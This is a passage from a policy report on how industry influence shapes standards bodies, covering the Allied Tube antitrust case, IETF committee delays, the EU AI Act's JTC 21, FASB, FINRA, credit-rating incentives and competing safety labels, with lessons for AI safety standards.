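In the second case, companies did win a vote. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which most states had adopted into law, often word for word. Carlon, a company owned by Indian Head, wanted the code to permit its plastic tubing for electrical wires. Without that permission, it could not sell the tubing in most of the country. Steel companies, including Allied Tube & Conduit, sold a competing product.

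The association's expert panel approved the tubing, subject to a vote at a members' meeting in May 1980. Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote. Allied's lawyer said in the oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head, Inc* (US Supreme Court, 1988) that the company gathered 155 members for the meeting, including its executives, employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. Together the steel companies had 230 votes. Members rejected the tubing by 394 votes to 390.

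The steel companies' 230 votes were only 29% of the total, less than the one-third that ANSI's criteria would allow a single group on a safety committee. They were enough because the vote was close and needed only a simple majority. If all 230 went against the tubing, it would have won by 390 to 164 without them. Openness is normally a virtue in a standards body, but this meeting was so open that a company with money could bring in as many voters as it needed.

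Allied had a serious argument about safety. The lower courts accepted that there was scientific evidence that the tubing was hazardous in a fire, and when the association allowed it in 1984, it limited its use to buildings of up to three storeys. Carlon had also appealed within the association and lost. But the jury found that Allied had subverted the process and awarded Carlon $3.8 million before trebling, according to Judge Lumbard's appeals court opinion.

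Allied claimed immunity under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which lets companies campaign together for laws that would hurt their competitors. The doctrine arose from a case in which railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign against truckers. Allied's lawyer argued that the electrical code was effectively legislation because so many states adopted it automatically. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in June 1988 by seven votes to two, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*. According to LexPlug's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*, the doctrine does not protect an economically interested company that conspires to influence a private standards body, even one whose standards many governments adopt, if the harm to competition comes directly from the private action.

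### What competitors may agree on

Neither case stops competitors from writing a safety standard together, or from keeping a dangerous product out of it. In Hydrolevel the Court noted that the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation that health or safety considerations reasonably supported. Allied could have sent its engineers to the meeting to argue about the fire risk, but it was held liable for sending people to outvote the other side.

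Competitors can therefore agree on how to test a product, what result counts as safe and how to report it, as long as they have real technical reasons and follow a fair process. They run a much greater legal risk if they use a standard to fix prices, divide up customers or shut out a particular competitor. Standards bodies usually address this risk in their procedures. WDMA, for example, requires meetings among competitors to follow antitrust law.

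A balanced committee can restrain firms, but it can also help them defend a standard in court. If outsiders voted for the standard and the committee answered every objection in writing, the firms have evidence that safety was the reason for it. A committee made up only of firms has weaker evidence to offer. For AI developers, a shared test for dangerous cyber capability looks fairly safe legally under these rules, but an agreement not to release any model before a certain date looks riskier. The frontier laboratories' plan for a joint authority raises similar worries.

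### How commercial interests slow a committee down

Even when nobody cheats, a committee can take a long time to agree if its members have a lot of money at stake. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010, final version 2012), Simcoe measured this delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which produces many of the internet's standards. Mueller and Yoo note that the IETF has no formal membership and that anyone can join its mailing lists and meetings.

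Simcoe studied the period from 1993 to 2003, when the internet became a large business and companies became more involved in the committees. He measured the private sector's share of participation in each committee and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Simply comparing this share with the time each standard took could mislead, because committees may slow down for other reasons, such as harder technical problems or a publishing backlog.

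He therefore used a control group of IETF documents that describe new ideas without endorsing them. These documents go through the same publication process as standards, often in the same committees, but companies have much less reason to fight over them. If standards slow down more than these documents as companies' share rises, the difference is probably due to conflict over what the IETF will endorse.

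Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. The private sector's share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which works out at nearly eight more months for a typical standard. The effect grew over time and was larger for the kinds of standard where technology was changing fastest. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer. Simcoe suggests these authors were less able, or less willing, to make concessions.

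His model shows why this might happen. Each committee member sponsors a design, and the designs improve over time. In each round, the member with the best design offers it to the others, perhaps with a concession such as a cheap patent licence, and everyone has to agree. A member whose own design would lose accepts a design of quality x only if

π(x, 0) + γb ≥ βV

Here π(x, 0) is what the losing member gains from having the standard, b is the concession, and V is what that member expects to gain from continuing to argue. β reduces V because that benefit comes later. γ is the share, from 0 to 1, of the concession's value that reaches the losing member.

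Some delay is useful in this model because waiting may give the committee a better design. If members gain nothing extra when their own design wins, or if concessions are as good as cash (γ = 1), the committee stops at the best time for its members as a whole. If winning is valuable and concessions are inefficient, members hold out too long.

Antitrust law may contribute to the problem, because standards bodies often limit payments between members for fear of lawsuits. Simcoe notes that a 2004 law freed registered standards bodies from triple damages, which should make compromise easier. The law also partly addresses Powell's objection in Hydrolevel.

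Simcoe's estimate comes from a single organisation, the IETF, so eight months is not a forecast for AI. The IETF writes compatibility standards, which companies generally want even if they disagree about the details. But a company that expects a safety standard to cost it money may be happy with no standard, and would then benefit from every month of delay. Commercial interests could therefore well slow an AI safety committee more than they slowed the IETF.

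### JTC 21 and the standards for the EU AI Act

CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21 has faced complaints about industry's influence over the AI Act's harmonised standards, and has also been slow. The committee dates from 2021 and has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). National standards bodies nominate the experts.

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, argued in *Bias baked in* that the technology industry had far too much weight in this work. According to Fabbri's *Big Tech's Influence on EU AI Standards Raises Concerns*, CEO found that over half of the committee's members represented companies or consultancies. Only 23 people in CEO's sample (16%) came from academia and 13 (9%) from civil society.

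Those percentages imply a sample of around 145 people, at most about half of the committee. CEO complained that JTC 21 had no public list of participants, so a complete count would have been difficult. Under ANSI's rules, any interested party could have asked for the voting members' names, affiliations and interest categories.

If CEO's sample is representative, the combined share of companies and consultancies exceeded both the one-third limit that ANSI's criteria set for a safety standard and the looser limit of one-half. But CEO's group is broader than ANSI's category of producers, because it would include a bank or hospital supplier that buys AI systems, which ANSI would class as a user. The final votes also belong to national standards bodies, not to individual experts, so CEO's figures are better evidence about who writes the drafts than about who could block them. Drafting is still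 important, because most people who vote on a long technical document will change only a small part of it.

Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) also criticised the committee's secrecy, including its lack of public minutes and its confidentiality rules. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle for standards organisations, and that participants must follow a code of conduct, which they hear about at the start of each meeting. This doesn't answer the complaint about the missing list of participants, because a code of conduct may improve how participants behave but doesn't tell outsiders who they are.

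CEO took the matter to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. That September, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in adopting these standards (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025).

JTC 21 has made some effort to include others. Its Task Group Inclusiveness reviews the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which explains the committee's work to outsiders. EU law gives groups that represent consumers, workers and other social interests a recognised place in standardisation, but according to Fabbri's article they have no votes, so they have to persuade people who do.

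The article also lists high fees among the barriers for civil society. Staff time is probably a larger cost. A big company can pay someone to read drafts and attend meetings for several years, while a small charity might have one person working on all of AI policy and be unable to afford to fill an open seat. Some working groups would have welcomed more help. James Davenport, who led one, asked in his slides for more input on data governance and life cycles, and told readers to seek a nomination from their national standards body or send him suggestions (Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*).

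According to Euronews (2025), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that CEN-CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI by June 2025, most of them adopted from the international bodies ISO and IEC. The quality management standard, EN 18286, was adopted in July 2026, more than three years after the request.

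Simcoe's results suggest that industry's large share of the seats may have contributed to the delay, but nobody has measured this for JTC 21. Other plausible causes are that the Commission made its request before legislators had finished the Act, that the subject was new, and that at least one working group was short of contributors. A committee with more outsiders might not have been faster, given how long academic and non-profit proposals took at the IETF.

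Delay has nevertheless helped companies that dislike the Act. Without harmonised standards, they would have had to prove compliance on their own once the duties on high-risk systems began, which gave them a reason to want the standards on time. The EU weakened that reason by postponing those duties. In late 2026 the committee therefore has about a year to finish its remaining work before the first of them apply, and companies have learned that the deadlines can be postponed.

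Some critics object to delegating this work to a private body at all. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory called it "deeply problematic" and told Euronews that the EU was using standard-setting for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias. He has a point, because how much bias is acceptable in a hiring system, for example, is not a technical question.

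The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that the experts think the present system works well for making products compatible and for minimum levels of health and safety protection. They propose a "twin track" for digital legislation, in which a public authority, the European Commission, would be in charge of the drafting and companies could still contribute their knowledge. The Commission would need enough technical staff to judge what the companies told it, and it would be more exposed to political pressure than a private committee.

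## Independent boards that the industry funds but does not run

Most people on a balanced committee still work for an organisation with a stake in the vote. Companies have less control over an independent board. They can fund it, object to its drafts and see former employees join it, but they do not decide what its standards require.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) and FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, have worked roughly this way in the United States for decades. FASB only writes rules, while FINRA both writes and enforces them.

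### Five levers of control

Control of a board depends on who appoints its members, who sits on it, who pays for it, who must be heard before it decides, and who can overrule it.

Whoever appoints a board's members can influence it without giving orders, by choosing sympathetic people. The rules on who may serve cover members' other jobs, recent careers and investments. A funder has power over the board if it can stop paying or pay a rival instead. A right to be heard might mean a chance to comment, or it might require the board to answer. Anyone who can block or cancel a finished decision, such as a regulator, a court or a legislature, can overrule the board.

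Firms can safely have a lot of input, because that is how their knowledge reaches the board. Their funding is also fairly safe if it is compulsory. A board loses its independence much faster when firms control the appointments or the seats. The power to overrule the board is more difficult to handle, because the board needs some outside check on bad decisions, but a company that loses an argument within the board will try to use that check to reverse the result.

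### Two accounting bodies that depended on the profession

In the 1930s, Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power over the accounts of public companies, but the SEC left most of the detail to accountants. Until 1959, the rules came from the Committee on Accounting Procedure, a part-time body within the accountants' professional institute. It took problems one at a time and often allowed several treatments of the same transaction, so two similar companies could report quite different profits.

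The institute then set up the Accounting Principles Board, which was supposed to do more research and be more consistent. Its members were still unpaid and kept their jobs, mostly at accounting firms whose clients had to follow the rules. In 1962 Congress created a tax credit for companies that bought equipment, and the board told companies to spread the benefit over the equipment's life instead of counting it all as profit at once. Some of the largest accounting firms refused to hold their clients to this. The SEC said it would accept either method, and in 1964 the board gave in and allowed both.

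The Wheat Report, which the institute commissioned, recommended a new structure in March 1972. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*, the reformers hoped to settle doubts about independence by replacing volunteers with seven full-time employees. The report also proposed a new foundation "separate from all existing professional bodies", according to the Financial Accounting Foundation's *From the President's Desk*. The foundation's nine trustees would appoint the board and raise its money. FASB started work in 1973.

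### How FASB keeps companies at a distance

FASB still has seven full-time members. The chair serves one seven-year term, and the other members can serve up to two five-year terms. Lugo reports in *FASB Chair Hopefuls Face a Conflicts Test Tougher Than Congress* that finalists may have to list everything they own and sell shares in individual companies before they start. They may also have to give up outside work. The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the rules most other countries use, generally relies on members to disclose conflicts and step aside.

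People who know the industry can still serve under these rules. Richard Jones, the current chair, spent more than 30 years at Ernst & Young. Hillary Salo, a former audit partner at KPMG, will succeed him in July 2027 (Cohn, 2026, *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair*). For another seat opening at the same time, the foundation wanted someone who had prepared company accounts, for example as a chief financial officer. Such members bring knowledge and probably some assumptions from their old employers, but those employers no longer pay them.

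The foundation's trustees make the appointments. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, lets the SEC recognise a private standards body only if most of its trustees have had no ties to an accounting firm for at least two years. The trustees can also change how the board works. In 2008 they cut it from seven members to five and let the chair set the agenda. They later restored the two seats, and in 2013 they gave agenda decisions back to a majority of the board (*New agenda process seeks transparency for FASB, GASB*, Journal of Accountancy, 2013).

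Before 2002, FASB relied partly on donations from accounting firms and companies, which could have threatened to stop giving. Sarbanes-Oxley replaced the donations with a compulsory fee on public companies, roughly in proportion to their market value. A company's fee does not depend on whether it likes a new standard. FASB also earns money from publishing and investments, and the SEC reviews its budget every year, according to CFO Dive.

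Companies still have plenty of chances to be heard. An advisory council meets quarterly, according to FASB's *Nomination for Financial Accounting Standards Advisory Council Membership*, and a separate committee represents small businesses. That committee's recent appointees include chief accounting officers and audit firm partners, ABF Journal reports.

FASB set up the Emerging Issues Task Force in 1984 to settle narrow accounting questions before companies started answering them in different ways. Its members are auditors, company accountants and investors, who keep their jobs while they serve. At first, an answer they agreed on could become accepted practice without a FASB vote. Since the early 2000s FASB has had to ratify each answer, so people from the industry can do much of the detailed work without making the final decision.

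### One standard from agenda to vote

In 2023 FASB issued a standard that makes companies reveal more about the taxes they pay. A company must now name each country or state that receives at least 5% of its total income tax payments. FASB had published earlier drafts on tax disclosure in 2016 and 2019 but finished neither.

A project of this kind starts with staff research and a vote to put it on the agenda. The board then discusses it in public meetings, with the agenda published in advance, according to MyEducator's *Development of Accounting Standards*. In March 2023 a majority of the board approved a full draft and opened it to public comment until the end of May. Investors supported the proposal, but many companies didn't, and 15 Republican members of the House of Representatives argued that it would reveal too much about American companies' operations to foreign competitors. The board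 discussed the comments in public, changed parts of the draft and issued the final standard that December. It also published its reasons, as it does for every standard, along with those of any member who votes against it.

The board can pass a standard with four of its seven votes. Between 1991 and 2002 the trustees required five, so three members could block one. The higher threshold mainly helped people who preferred no change, as it did on the 30-seat committee.

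Lumen Learning's *The Role of the FASB* explains that the SEC has designated FASB as the standard setter for public companies, and that state accountancy boards also treat its standards as authoritative. FASB cannot fine a company that ignores its standards, but a public company has to follow them to stay on a stock exchange.

### Companies that lost at FASB and went to Congress

The hardest test of FASB's independence began in June 1993, when it proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 and it gives its staff a million options to buy shares at $50 within the next ten years. Under the old rule, the company counted only the difference between the two prices on the day of the grant, which was zero, so it reported no expense. But the options have value because the share price may rise. If a pricing model values each one at $20,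 the company has paid its staff $20 million, or $5 million a year if they earn the options over four years.

Technology companies, which paid their staff heavily in options, objected that counting options as an expense would wreck their reported profits. FASB received more than 1,700 letters, most of them hostile. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging it to drop the plan, and a later bill would have made every new accounting standard subject to an SEC vote. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, also pressed FASB to retreat, and later called doing so his biggest mistake in the job. FASB dropped the requirement in December 1994. Its 1995 standard recommended counting options as an expense but let companies put the figure in a footnote instead, and nearly all of them chose the footnote.

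After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, hundreds of companies began to count options as an expense voluntarily, and in March 2004 FASB again proposed to require it. The House voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited the requirement mostly to options held by a company's five top executives. The Senate never took up the bill, and FASB issued its standard in December.

FASB may have held out in 2004 because companies could no longer threaten its funding, but the politics had also changed. Investors had just lost a great deal of money to misleading accounts, and the Senate didn't intervene as it had in 1994.

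The financial crisis suggests that the compulsory fee was not enough to protect FASB's independence. Banks held mortgage securities whose market prices had collapsed, and accounting rules could force them to report the whole fall as a loss. The banks argued that prices in a panic were a poor guide to what the securities would eventually pay. At a hearing in March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, that Congress would act if the board did not do so within weeks. The board published proposals within days, allowed about two weeks for comment and voted on 2 April.

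One change applied to securities that a bank did not intend to sell and probably would not have to sell. If a bank had paid $100 for a bond whose price had fallen to $60, but expected to lose only $10 through missed payments, it could now deduct $10 from its profits instead of $40. The other $30 appeared elsewhere in its accounts. The board, which the trustees had recently cut to five members, passed this change by three votes to two.

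The banks had a reasonable technical case, and an SEC study had already recommended better guidance on measuring values in inactive markets. The hurry is harder to defend, because two weeks gave investors little time to respond and the deadline came from politicians whom the banks had lobbied.

### Pressure through the budget

The tax disclosure standard led to a newer kind of threat. Bloomberg Government's *GOP Targets Accounting Board Funds Over Tax Disclosure Rules* (2025) reported that in July 2025 House Republicans proposed barring the SEC from approving FASB's annual budget until FASB withdrew the standard. Thomson Reuters' *House GOP Calls for IRS, SEC Funding Cuts* notes that business lobbyists disliked the standard while investors supported it, and that the final compromise between the House and Senate left out the proposal.

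FASB kept its standard, but Congress had found that it could threaten FASB's funding through the agency that reviews the fee, even though companies could no longer withhold it. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive that the threat was "unprecedented". Flook and Leddy write in *House Panel Advances Bill Slashing IRS Enforcement Budget, SEC Funds* that the House committee's next spending bill dropped the threat, although in the accompanying report the committee still told the SEC to suggest ways of making the standard less burdensome.

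A budget review can have serious effects. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) approved a 9.4% cut to the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a separate body that inspects auditors, including a 52% cut to its chair's pay. The SEC described this as careful use of what is in effect a tax on companies. The SEC's chairman has been gentler with FASB, encouraging it in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* to consider amending its standards so that companies disclose less information that is immaterial.

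The international board has narrower oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes its predecessor as a club of the profession and says the SEC refused to recognise that body's rules unless it changed. In 2001 the members of the new board left their firms and went onto a foundation's payroll. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its decisions.

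Gadinis thinks AI needs a board of this kind. He points out that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, nearly every federal agency answers to the president, so a board that an agency can overrule is exposed to pressure from the White House too. But limiting regulators to a veto over appointments does not remove political pressure, because a country that adopts a board's standards can always threaten to stop using them. In October 2008, when the EU threatened to depart from the international standards, the board relaxed its own rules on banks' assets within days and skipped its usual consultation.

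### FINRA, from dealers' association to enforcer

FINRA's history starts with the Maloney Act of 1938, which let securities dealers form associations that would discipline their own members under the SEC's supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered as one the following year. In 2007 it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms to form FINRA. Since the 1980s nearly every American firm that sells securities to the public has had to belong, so an expelled firm can't simply keep selling them as a non-member.

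The dealers' association was once much closer to an industry club, and its record was poor. In the early 1990s it also owned the Nasdaq stock market. Economists noticed in 1994 that dealers there rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and cost investors money. The SEC censured the association in 1996 for failing to police the dealers properly. In the settlement, the association agreed to give at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry.

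FINRA now has 22 governors: 10 from the industry, 11 public governors and its chief executive. Public governors may have no "material business relationship" with a broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for customers or itself) or with a self-regulatory organisation. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large ones. The board appoints the others from candidates its nominating committee chooses. Governors serve three-year terms, normally no more than two in a row.

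With all 22 present, the 11 public governors have exactly half the votes and need the chief executive or one industry governor to reach a majority. The industry governors need two more votes. FINRA therefore only just counts as an independent board, and only because its chief executive doesn't work for a member firm. Its chair, Scott Curtis, does work for one, as chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial. Member firms re-elected him as a governor in July 2026, and the board had already chosen him for another term as chair, according to FINRA (2026).

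### How a FINRA rule passes

FINRA's staff draft a rule, often with advice from committees that include member firms. FINRA limits the industry's share of seats on some of these committees, and at least one must draw half its members from outside the industry (FINRA, *Special Notice*, 2026). FINRA may ask for public comments on the draft before its board votes.

An important rule approved by FINRA's board still needs the SEC's approval. The SEC publishes the proposal, takes comments itself and must decide whether the rule is consistent with federal securities law. It normally has 45 days but can take up to 240. Some minor changes and fees take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them afterwards. The SEC can also amend or delete an existing FINRA rule on its own initiative.

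FindKnowDo's *FINRA Board of Governors Approves Five Rule Proposals Under Rule Modernization Initiative* reports that the board approved five proposals to modernise its rules at its first meeting of 2026. Curtis welcomed them for "reducing unnecessary burdens on member firms". One of the changes, allowing electronic delivery of documents, is hardly a sign of capture. But the head of the body that made the proposals works for a firm that benefits from them, and the SEC's review is an outsider's main reason not to worry about this.

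The review can be slow when someone other than FINRA wants a rule changed. In 2021 an annuity seller asked the SEC to cancel or amend three FINRA rules on arbitration. The SEC refused, and in July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that it had not properly explained its refusal and told it to reconsider, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit remands SEC’s denial of FINRA arbitration rule challenge* (2026).

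### Examinations and punishments

FINRA's examiners inspect firms, so it does not have to rely on firms' own reports, as the early chemical industry programme did. A routine examination and investor complaints exposed Eric Smith, who controlled a broker-dealer but had never registered with FINRA. He had prepared bond offering documents that contained false or misleading statements, and four investors had put in $130,000. FINRA ordered him to repay the money and barred him from working with any member firm (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). The SEC upheld the decision, and so did a federal appeals court in June 2026.

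A contested case first goes to a FINRA hearing panel, which usually includes people with industry experience. The firm or broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. Many cases settle. The trading platform Tastytrade, for example, agreed to pay $850,000 over claims that it had not properly checked whether customers were getting good prices, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*.

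The nuclear operators' institute had to wait for a federal agency to close a plant, whereas FINRA can start a case and impose a fine itself. This power makes FINRA's rules enforceable, but it has also repeatedly brought FINRA into court.

### The constitutional challenges

FINRA's opponents argue that it does the government's work without the limits that apply to government. The president doesn't appoint its officials, and people it punishes don't get a jury. The New Civil Liberties Alliance argues in *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) that if FINRA is private, the SEC has to supervise its investigations and prosecutions far more closely. The group supports Frank Black, a broker who, by its account, spent ten years contesting more than $70,000 in sanctions without a court hearing the merits of his case.

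The best-known challenge comes from Alpine Securities, which FINRA fined $2.3 million and ordered expelled in 2022 for allegedly overcharging customers. An appeals court later found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, and Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) noted that this left room for later challenges. The Trump administration had opposed Alpine's petition, but on the ground that this was the wrong case for the question, according to A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA’s Enforcement Powers*.

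In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's suit. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that she found most of the claims inadequate and ruled that the jury-trial claim belonged in an appeals court. She relied heavily on the SEC's power to change FINRA's rules and reverse its punishments, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers, replied that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because it relies on a record that FINRA's own procedures produced. Alpine plans to appeal. In the meantime, FINRA has changed its rules so that it cannot expel a firm without an SEC review.

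Courts have not settled whether brokers in FINRA cases are entitled to a jury. In Smith's case the judges wrote that he "may well have been entitled" to one, but he had not raised the point with the SEC in time. *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) reports that another broker asked the Supreme Court in October 2026 to consider FINRA's fines, and argued that raising his objections with the SEC first would have been futile. Black's lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation claim in *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* (2026) that a North Carolina judge agreed with them on every point of substance in March. But the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Finra Sidestep Broker Challenge as Judge Defers to 4th Cir* (2026) reports, so his views on the merits did not decide the matter.

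FASB avoids most of these problems because it does not investigate or punish anyone. A body that both sets standards and enforces them needs a government agency that can reverse its punishments. Such oversight has also kept FINRA's powers mostly intact in court so far.

### How public are the public governors?

Another criticism is that FINRA's public governors are close to the industry. Tim Carter was chief financial officer of the broker-dealer Piper Sandler, and Moira Kilcoyne was a chief information officer at Morgan Stanley. When FINRA appointed Gus Sauter, formerly chief investment officer of the fund manager Vanguard, and Derrick Roman, a former PwC partner, as public governors, InvestmentNews' *Finra names new members to its board* counted them among "seasoned industry veterans". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a worry about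 "composition drift", in which public members' changing conflicts of interest gradually pull a board away from the public's priorities.

The usual reply is that a governor who has worked at a brokerage is harder to mislead. Retired executives no longer depend on the firms for a salary, and several other public governors have other backgrounds. Three held senior posts at the SEC or Ontario's securities regulator, and Heather Traeger is general counsel of a Texas teachers' pension fund, which has an interest in how brokers treat investors. The SEC can also review the board's decisions.

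This is a good argument for having some former executives on the board, but a weaker one for calling them public members. FASB's members come from the industry too, but they work full time and sell any investments of their own that could create a conflict. FINRA's public governors serve part-time, and a long career in an industry can shape someone's idea of a reasonable regulatory burden long after they leave. A longer gap between leaving a firm and taking a public seat would help, as would a few seats reserved for people who represent ordinary investors.

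### Credit ratings and the danger of choosing whom to pay

FASB and FINRA get most of their money from industry. So do credit-rating agencies, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Their record before 2008 is the best argument against letting an industry pay the organizations that judge it. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when the large agencies began charging the issuers, the companies and banks that sell the bonds. This arrangement is usually called "issuer pays".

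An issuer can ask several agencies what rating they expect to give and hire the most generous, a form of forum shopping, so an agency that is too strict loses the fee. The danger grew in the 2000s, when a few banks brought agencies a steady flow of large, complicated mortgage securities and losing one bank could mean losing many deals. A federal inquiry later found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The payment system does not explain all of the failure, because the agencies also used poor models and assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country, but it gave them little reason to look for their own mistakes.

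The Council on Foreign Relations article calls this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. That arrangement is less like FASB's, because a company that pays FASB's fee cannot take the money to a more lenient board, and a single standard applies to every company, so FASB earns nothing by pleasing any one of them. FINRA's members pay fees based on things like their revenue and trading, and have no comparable regulator to switch to. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, which gives it a small incentive to punish too much. The risk of leniency is greatest for a body that tests or certifies particular products, because a client can take its next product elsewhere.

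Charging investors again would not fully solve the problem, since a large investor that already owns a bond may not want it downgraded. In 2010 the Senate voted for a different remedy, a board that would assign rating agencies to some new securities so that issuers could not choose them. The final law required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the remedy could work. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some of the factories, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a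 factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it doesn't separate the effect of the payment from that of the rechecks. The central fund could have worked the same way with the factories' own money.

The table compares FASB and FINRA on the five levers.

| Lever | FASB | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Trustees of a separate foundation, most with no recent ties to accounting firms | Member firms elect seven governors; the board appoints the other industry governors and the public ones |
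| Who sits | Seven full-time members who give up their old jobs and any conflicting investments | Ten industry governors, 11 part-time public governors and the chief executive |
| Who pays | Public companies, through a compulsory fee; some publishing and investment income | Member firms, through compulsory fees; also fines |
| Who must be heard | Anyone who comments on a draft; companies and investors also sit on advisory groups | Anyone who comments when the SEC publishes a proposal; member firms also sit on advisory committees |
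| Who can overrule | The SEC, which also reviews the budget; Congress, by law or by threatening to pass one | The SEC, on rules and punishments; federal courts; Congress, by law |

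## How competing standards weaken or strengthen a common norm

Firms bound by FASB or FINRA cannot switch to a rival, but most standards bodies have no such monopoly. A company that wants to call its timber sustainable, for example, can choose among several labels with different owners and rules.

When several standards cover the same matter and none takes precedence, they can weaken a common norm, because firms stop expecting each other to follow the same practice and may drift towards the least demanding standard. Competition can also strengthen a norm if rival bodies have to improve their standards to be taken seriously.

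### When standards really compete

An industry can have many standards without proliferation. A car must meet one standard for its brakes and another for its seat belts, and neither can replace the other because they cover different things.

Standards can also fit inside one another. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies forests around the world, sets international principles, and national groups write detailed standards that apply them to local forests. A Swedish forest owner who follows the Swedish standard also follows the principles. In other cases, two documents are versions of the same text, as when the British and German standards bodies each publish their own edition of a European standard with the same requirements.

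A simple test for competition between standards is whether a firm can offer one in place of another. For example, two timber certificates compete if a retailer will accept either one from a timber company. Many standards overlap only partly, so they may compete on one subject but not on others.

### The argument that rivalry weakens a norm

The usual argument against competing standards assumes that firms can choose which standard to follow, that buyers cannot tell the labels apart and so pay the same for either, and that a stricter standard costs more to meet. If all three assumptions hold, firms will move to the weakest standard, because following a stricter one raises their costs without earning them anything extra. The result resembles the adverse selection in Responsible Care, except that poor performers can now join a separate, weaker programme.

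Standards bodies may also become more lenient over time. If they depend on fees from the firms they certify, they have the same incentive to please their clients that credit-rating agencies had.

But any of the premises can be false. Firms have no choice if a law, a contract or a dominant customer requires a particular standard. Ordinary shoppers may not be able to tell labels apart, but a large retailer can hire someone who can. A strict standard can cost less than a lax one over time if it prevents expensive accidents. Whether competing standards weaken a norm therefore depends on the industry.

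### An example with two safety labels

Suppose buyers will pay 6 more for a product with a strict safety label and 2 more for one with a lenient label. The strict label costs the firm 4 and the lenient one costs 1. The firm can charge whatever buyers think the label is worth.

| Situation | Firm's gain from the strict label | Firm's gain from the lenient label | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strict label exists | 6 − 4 = 2 | Not available | Strict |
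| Both exist and buyers can tell them apart | 6 − 4 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | Strict |
| Buyers cannot tell them apart, and half the firms use each | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Lenient |
| Buyers cannot tell them apart, and all firms have switched | 2 − 4 = −2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | Lenient |
| Buyers can tell them apart, but outsiders suffer much of the harm | 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 | 2 − 1 = 1 | Lenient |

Adding a lenient label does no damage as long as buyers can tell it from the strict one. If they can't, both labels earn the same price, which depends on what buyers expect on average. With half the firms using each label, that price is 4. At any price, a firm gains 3 more from the lenient label because it costs 3 less. Firms keep switching until nobody uses the strict label and the price has fallen to 2. Each firm then gains 1, down from 2 when only the strict label existed. No firm can profitably return to the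 strict label on its own, because it would pay 4 for a label that earns 2.

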